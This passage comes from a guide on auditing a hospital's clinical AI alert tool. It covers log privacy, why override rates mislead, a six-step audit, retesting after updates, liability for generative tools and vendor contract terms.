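
The same data would let a manager see how long each nurse took, which explanations she skipped and when she paused. Nurses who expect their manager to look may open every explanation and leave it on screen unread, which makes the log less accurate as well as making work unpleasant. The hospital should agree on rules with staff before launch, for example:

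- Routine audits use codes instead of names, and a small group outside line management holds the key.
- That group uses the key only for a serious incident or when the nurse asks.
- Reports leave out any group of fewer than 10 people.
- The hospital deletes second-by-second timings after a few months, unless an incident investigation needs them.

Codes give little protection on a small ward where only one nurse works most nights, and a court may order the hospital to identify her. Staff should know both limits when they agree to the rules.

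### One override rate, two very different hospitals

Hospitals often count overrides because the number is easy to get. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are true, and nurses at each hospital dismiss 900.

| | Nurses dismiss only false alerts | Nurses dismiss alerts at random |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts dismissed | 0 | About 90 |
| True alerts acted on | 100 | About 10 |
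| False alerts acted on | 0 | About 90 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |

At the first hospital, nurses miss nothing and waste no effort on the alerts they answer. At the second, about 90 patients who needed attention don't benefit from the alert. A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. It could fall because the alerts have become more accurate or because nurses have stopped challenging them.

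Reviewing a random sample of dismissed alerts would quickly show the difference between the two hospitals. Among 100 dismissed alerts, reviewers would find no true alerts at the first hospital and about 10 at the second. If they check only 59 of the 900 and find no true alerts, the rest could still contain about 43 (the 95% upper limit), nearly half of all the true alerts. They would need to check about 230 with the same result to rule out 10 or more.

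### Measures that show more

Results by shift can reveal a problem that the overall figures hide. With the threshold at 0.25, the ward score raises 490 alerts per 10,000 patients, 300 of them correct. Suppose they divide evenly between day and night:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 245 | 245 |
| Override rate | 41% (100 of 245) | 41% (100 of 245) |
| Correct alerts dismissed | 7% (10 of 150) | 20% (30 of 150) |
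| False alerts that led to treatment | 5% (5 of 95) | 26% (25 of 95) |
| Median time from alert to new observations | 6 minutes | 14 minutes |

The night nurses dismiss three times as many correct alerts as the day nurses and treat more patients who don't need treatment. This suggests they have less time to assess each patient, so the hospital should look at night staffing before it orders more training. The same comparison by profession, experience and ward may reveal other differences, although a single ward will have too few alerts for a firm conclusion.

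The hospital should measure response time from the alert to new observations, because a nurse can close a message in two seconds without seeing the patient. Unanswered alerts have no response time, and leaving them out makes a ward look faster than it is. The hospital should report them separately, as the share of alerts still unanswered after 15 minutes.

Comparing the outcomes of accepted and dismissed alerts can make good nurses look bad. A correct alert looks false if the nurse's response prevents the deterioration, but true if she dismisses it and the patient deteriorates. Raw outcomes therefore overstate how often she accepts false alerts and dismisses true ones. Reviewers can reduce this error by judging each patient's condition from the observations and results available at the time. Treatment alone is weaker evidence, since the alert may have prompted treatment that the patient didn't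 need.

None of these measures covers patients who never triggered an alert. Among those who deteriorated anyway, the hospital should track the share for whom staff called for help before the emergency. If that share falls, nurses may have started to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance.

### An audit in six steps

1. Confirm that the deployed screen matches the tested one. The auditor takes screenshots on the ward's own computers and phones, using an ordinary nurse's account, and compares the wording, position, threshold and number of clicks with the tested version. If they differ, the earlier test results no longer describe what nurses see.
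2. Replay old cases. The auditor sends the inputs for about 50 past patients through a test copy of the record system and compares the scores and cards with the stored ones. The set should include missing blood results and a failed connection. If the version numbers match but the scores don't, somebody has changed the software without recording it. Generated text varies between runs, so for a note-writing tool the auditor runs each case several times and checks for particular facts, such as an allergy. Some cases should stay secret, so that nobody can adjust the tool to suit them.
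3. Sample decisions. The auditor draws separate random samples of accepted, dismissed and unanswered alerts, and of patients who deteriorated without an alert. Two clinicians who did not treat the patient judge each case before they learn the outcome. The results need scaling up by group: if 3 of 50 sampled dismissals were wrong, and nurses dismissed 900 alerts in all, about 54 were probably wrong.
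4. Interview users. Someone other than their manager asks nurses from every shift, including temporary staff, to describe their last alert and show what they did. The log cannot reveal workarounds, such as entering observations late so that an alert arrives after the medicine round.
5. Test the stop control. During a planned drill, with extra staff doing manual checks, the person responsible that night suspends the tool. The auditor confirms that a notice appears on every affected screen, that messages to phones stop and that restarting doesn't release a backlog of old alerts.
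6. Report and correct. Every fault needs a responsible person, a deadline and a repeat test. The wards should hear what the audit found, especially if nurses reported the problem.

A hospital might do all six steps once a year and look at the main figures monthly. The third step is harder for tools that take cases away from clinicians. Shojaei and colleagues suggest randomly checking a fixed proportion of the scans that the prostate tool rules out without a radiologist. If the tool rules out 1,000 scans and 10 of them show a significant cancer, a 5% sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of the 10. Feedback from urologists and pathologists who later see the same patients, which Shojaei and colleagues also suggest, is therefore just as important.

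Some audit findings have legal reporting deadlines and cannot wait for the audit report. Under the EU's device rules, a manufacturer has at most 2 days to report a serious threat to public health, 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration, and 15 days for other serious incidents. In the United States, if a device may have caused a death, the hospital has 10 working days to report it to the FDA and the manufacturer. It has the same time to report a serious injury to the manufacturer. Shojaei and colleagues advise hospitals to preserve the evidence and avoid local fixes during an investigation. If a screen is dangerous, suspending the tool protects patients and leaves the evidence unaltered, which rewording the alert would not reliably do.

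### Which changes need a new test

The audit describes the interface as it was on the day of the audit, and the next update may change the findings. How much the hospital has to retest depends on how the update could affect nurses' decisions. The table uses the tests from the previous section.

| Change | What to repeat | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction with no change in meaning | A look at the finished screen | Informatics team |
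| New wording, colour or position | Usability tasks for that message | Users, before the change; company and record vendor |
| New threshold | Silent running on recent patients, with a count of alerts per shift | Users, company |
| New release of the record system | Screenshots, replayed cases, stop control | Informatics team; users if anything looks different |
| Retrained model behind the same screen | Accuracy, threshold and wrong-advice tests | Users, with examples of new errors |
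| New language model or standing instructions | Replayed cases, and a wrong-advice test if the errors differ | Users |
| Advice becomes a prepared or automatic order | Everything, as for a new tool | Users, clinical leaders, company; the company checks with the regulator |

Shojaei and colleagues want the hospital to record who approved each threshold change, what checks they made and any temporary safeguards, such as sending borderline cases to a radiologist. They also want staff to confirm the installed model version after every update. For the ward score, an informatics team could check the version in a few minutes by running some of the replay cases.

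In the United States, a manufacturer can update a model without another submission to the FDA if it follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA authorised with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and the expected benefits and risks. For example, the ward score's plan might let the manufacturer retrain the model every six months if sensitivity stays at or above 60% on a fixed set of patients.

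Such a plan helps hospitals because the manufacturer can correct a weak model sooner. But it covers only the manufacturer's product, not the host's display. A retrained model that meets its accuracy target may also still need a new wrong-advice test. Whether the plan covers a reworded alert depends on what the manufacturer wrote in it. The hospital should ask for the list of permitted changes, and ask how the manufacturer will announce them and whether every site gets the same version.

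Generative tools can change in more ways. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes an August 2026 discussion paper in which the FDA lists the underlying model, prompts, guardrails and user interfaces among the parts that may change. Many products rely on another company's model, and The National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* notes that the model's owner may update it after the device's release. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That would make hospitals' logs more important to patient safety, although the discussion paper sets no requirements.

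Congress may also speed up changes. A Senate discussion draft, the PATIENT AI Act, would authorize the FDA to evaluate software modifications on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026).

Hospitals would find changes easier to follow if developers published them in a form that software can read. Michael Craige, who heads the company Precoh, proposed this instead of removing the source attributes. His article, *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, appeared in The Regulatory Review before HTI-5 was final. Developers would give each set of facts a version number and make it available through a standard connection, so that hospitals, payers and accreditors could check it continuously. Craige argues that the attributes were always meant mainly for purchasing and quality committees, not for clinicians at the bedside.

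The proposal would help a hospital notice a new model version the day it arrives. It would not by itself show whether the developer's facts are accurate or what the host displays. The proposal would be more useful for audits like this one if it also included the interface version, the default threshold and the date of the last user test.

### Who should do the audit

Everyone with good access to the ward score also has a reason to hope that the audit finds nothing.

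| Auditor | Access | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Patient records, staff and screens, but not the model's code | It chose the tool and may be liable for harm |
| Model company | The model, and results from many hospitals, but little of what happens around its card | It wants to keep selling the tool |
| Record vendor | Display settings and user logs | It may sell a competing score, and faults in the display are its own |
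| Accreditor | Site visits, policies and interviews, usually for a few days | The hospitals it inspects pay it |
| Regulator | Legal powers over the manufacturer, but few staff for each product | It may be reluctant to find fault with a product it cleared |
| Independent body, such as a university | Whatever the contracts allow | It depends on whoever pays, and may want future work |

Hospitals have to do most of the auditing because only their staff can follow an alert from the screen to the patient. Many are not ready. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations. In comments to the FDA, the American Hospital Association asked that monitoring not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive" and pointed to disparities among hospitals, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA Adopt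 Risk Based Oversight AI Enabled Medical Devices*. The concern is fair for a small hospital with no data analyst. But if such hospitals monitor less, their patients are less protected against the same tool's errors, so sharing an auditor among several hospitals would be better than dropping the checks.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance on AI in healthcare in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group whose members include health systems and technology companies. One of the guidance's seven elements is continuing quality monitoring. Others cover governance, risk and bias assessment, staff training and voluntary, confidential reporting of safety events. The guidance recommends more monitoring for riskier tools and a way to report problems to vendors. The two organisations said that more detailed playbooks and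 a voluntary certification would follow.

The guidance gives a hospital a good structure for its policies, but it is too general to specify what to log about a screen. A hospital could have a monitoring committee, a training programme and a reporting form without comparing the deployed alert card with the one used in the usability test. An accreditor could check this during a visit by asking a nurse to open an alert and the informatics team to provide the screenshot from the test.

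State rules may give hospitals another reason to keep such evidence. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that California has enacted a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgement when they use clinical AI. Figures showing that nurses override wrong alerts, and that nobody disciplines them for it, would be much stronger evidence of that independence than a policy document. The Federation of State Medical Boards also convened a group in October 2026 to start developing recommendations on overseeing clinicians' use of these tools.

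For the ward score, the hospital could sensibly collect the data and have clinicians from another hospital review the sampled decisions. The company and the record vendor should supply evidence and correct faults, but neither should choose the sample.

### Whether developers or clinicians should answer for generative tools

The FDA's discussion paper attracted more than 500 comments and brought an older disagreement into the open. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and health systems, asks the FDA in *Chamber Comments on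 FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) to make patient safety, clinician oversight and practicality central to the rules.

The American Medical Association's (AMA) October framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). It also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which may require a customer to cover a vendor's legal losses. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that on 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable for a defective clinical AI product.

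Developers can test a model on thousands of cases and see errors from many hospitals, but a clinician sees one fluent draft at a time and may have no way to notice what it omits. Shojaei and colleagues add that relying mainly on clinicians' vigilance may be unsustainable, because attention can decline under pressure to work quickly. These are strong reasons not to treat a clinician's signature as the main safeguard.

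A developer does not control everything that leads to an error. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many of these devices are built on other companies' models, which the developer may know little about, so it can be hard to attribute an error to the device itself. Hospitals and health record vendors also change what clinicians see.

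The AMA's separate framework for AI that performs clinical functions, mentioned earlier, assigns accountability by authority, control, knowledge of the risk and ability to prevent harm. Suppose a signed note omits a penicillin allergy, and the patient is then given penicillin. Under that principle, the answer depends on how the allergy went missing:

- If an untested model update dropped it from the draft, the developer should answer for the error.
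- If the draft contained a warning that the record system hid, the record vendor should.
- If the hospital had removed the allergy heading from its template, the hospital should.
- If the draft showed the allergy and the clinician deleted it without checking, the clinician should.

Real cases will often involve two or more of these at once. Telling them apart requires the model version, the original draft, a record of what was displayed and the clinician's edits. Without those records, the clinician is the easiest person to blame because their name is on the note. Groups that want to hold developers accountable for their tools therefore have good reason to demand better logs.

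The FDA cannot settle the whole dispute, because US courts decide most negligence and product liability claims under state law. It could still require developers to do more testing and monitoring. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the agency intends to turn the comments into formal guidance.

### Terms to put in the contract

A hospital has the most influence over vendors before it signs a contract. For the ward score, it needs matching terms in its contracts with the model company and the record vendor, because each holds part of the audit evidence. The periods below are examples.

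| Term | Who agrees to it | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the tested screens and the full usability reports | Both | Comparing the tested screen with the deployed one |
| Facts about the model and interface in a machine-readable file, with version numbers | Both | Detecting changes automatically |
| Export of every field in the log table, at no extra charge and for two years after the contract ends | Both | Sampling decisions and investigating late complaints |
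| A test copy of the record system connected to the current and previous versions of the score | Both | Replaying cases before and after an update |
| 30 days' notice of planned changes, and immediate notice of urgent fixes, including changes by suppliers | Both | Retesting in time |
| The right to postpone an update or return to the previous version | Company | Keeping a tested tool while checking a new one |
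| The right to suspend the tool without a financial penalty | Company | Acting on a safety concern at once |
| Access for an outside auditor, who may share safety findings and screenshots with regulators and other hospitals | Both | A review by someone with less at stake |
| Preservation of logs and help with investigations after an incident | Both | Finding the cause before an update removes the evidence |
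| Each party pays for harm from the parts it controls | Both | Avoiding a clause that makes the hospital cover a vendor's mistakes |

The right to postpone an update needs an exception for security fixes, because an old version may expose patient data. Vendors can protect trade secrets by letting the auditor inspect the code or the model's instructions without taking copies.

A small hospital probably won't get every term. It should insist on the log export and notice of changes, and could negotiate jointly with other hospitals that use the same record system. If a vendor refuses both of these terms, the hospital will have no reliable way to find out whether the ward score has changed or how nurses respond to it, and that is a good reason to buy a different tool.
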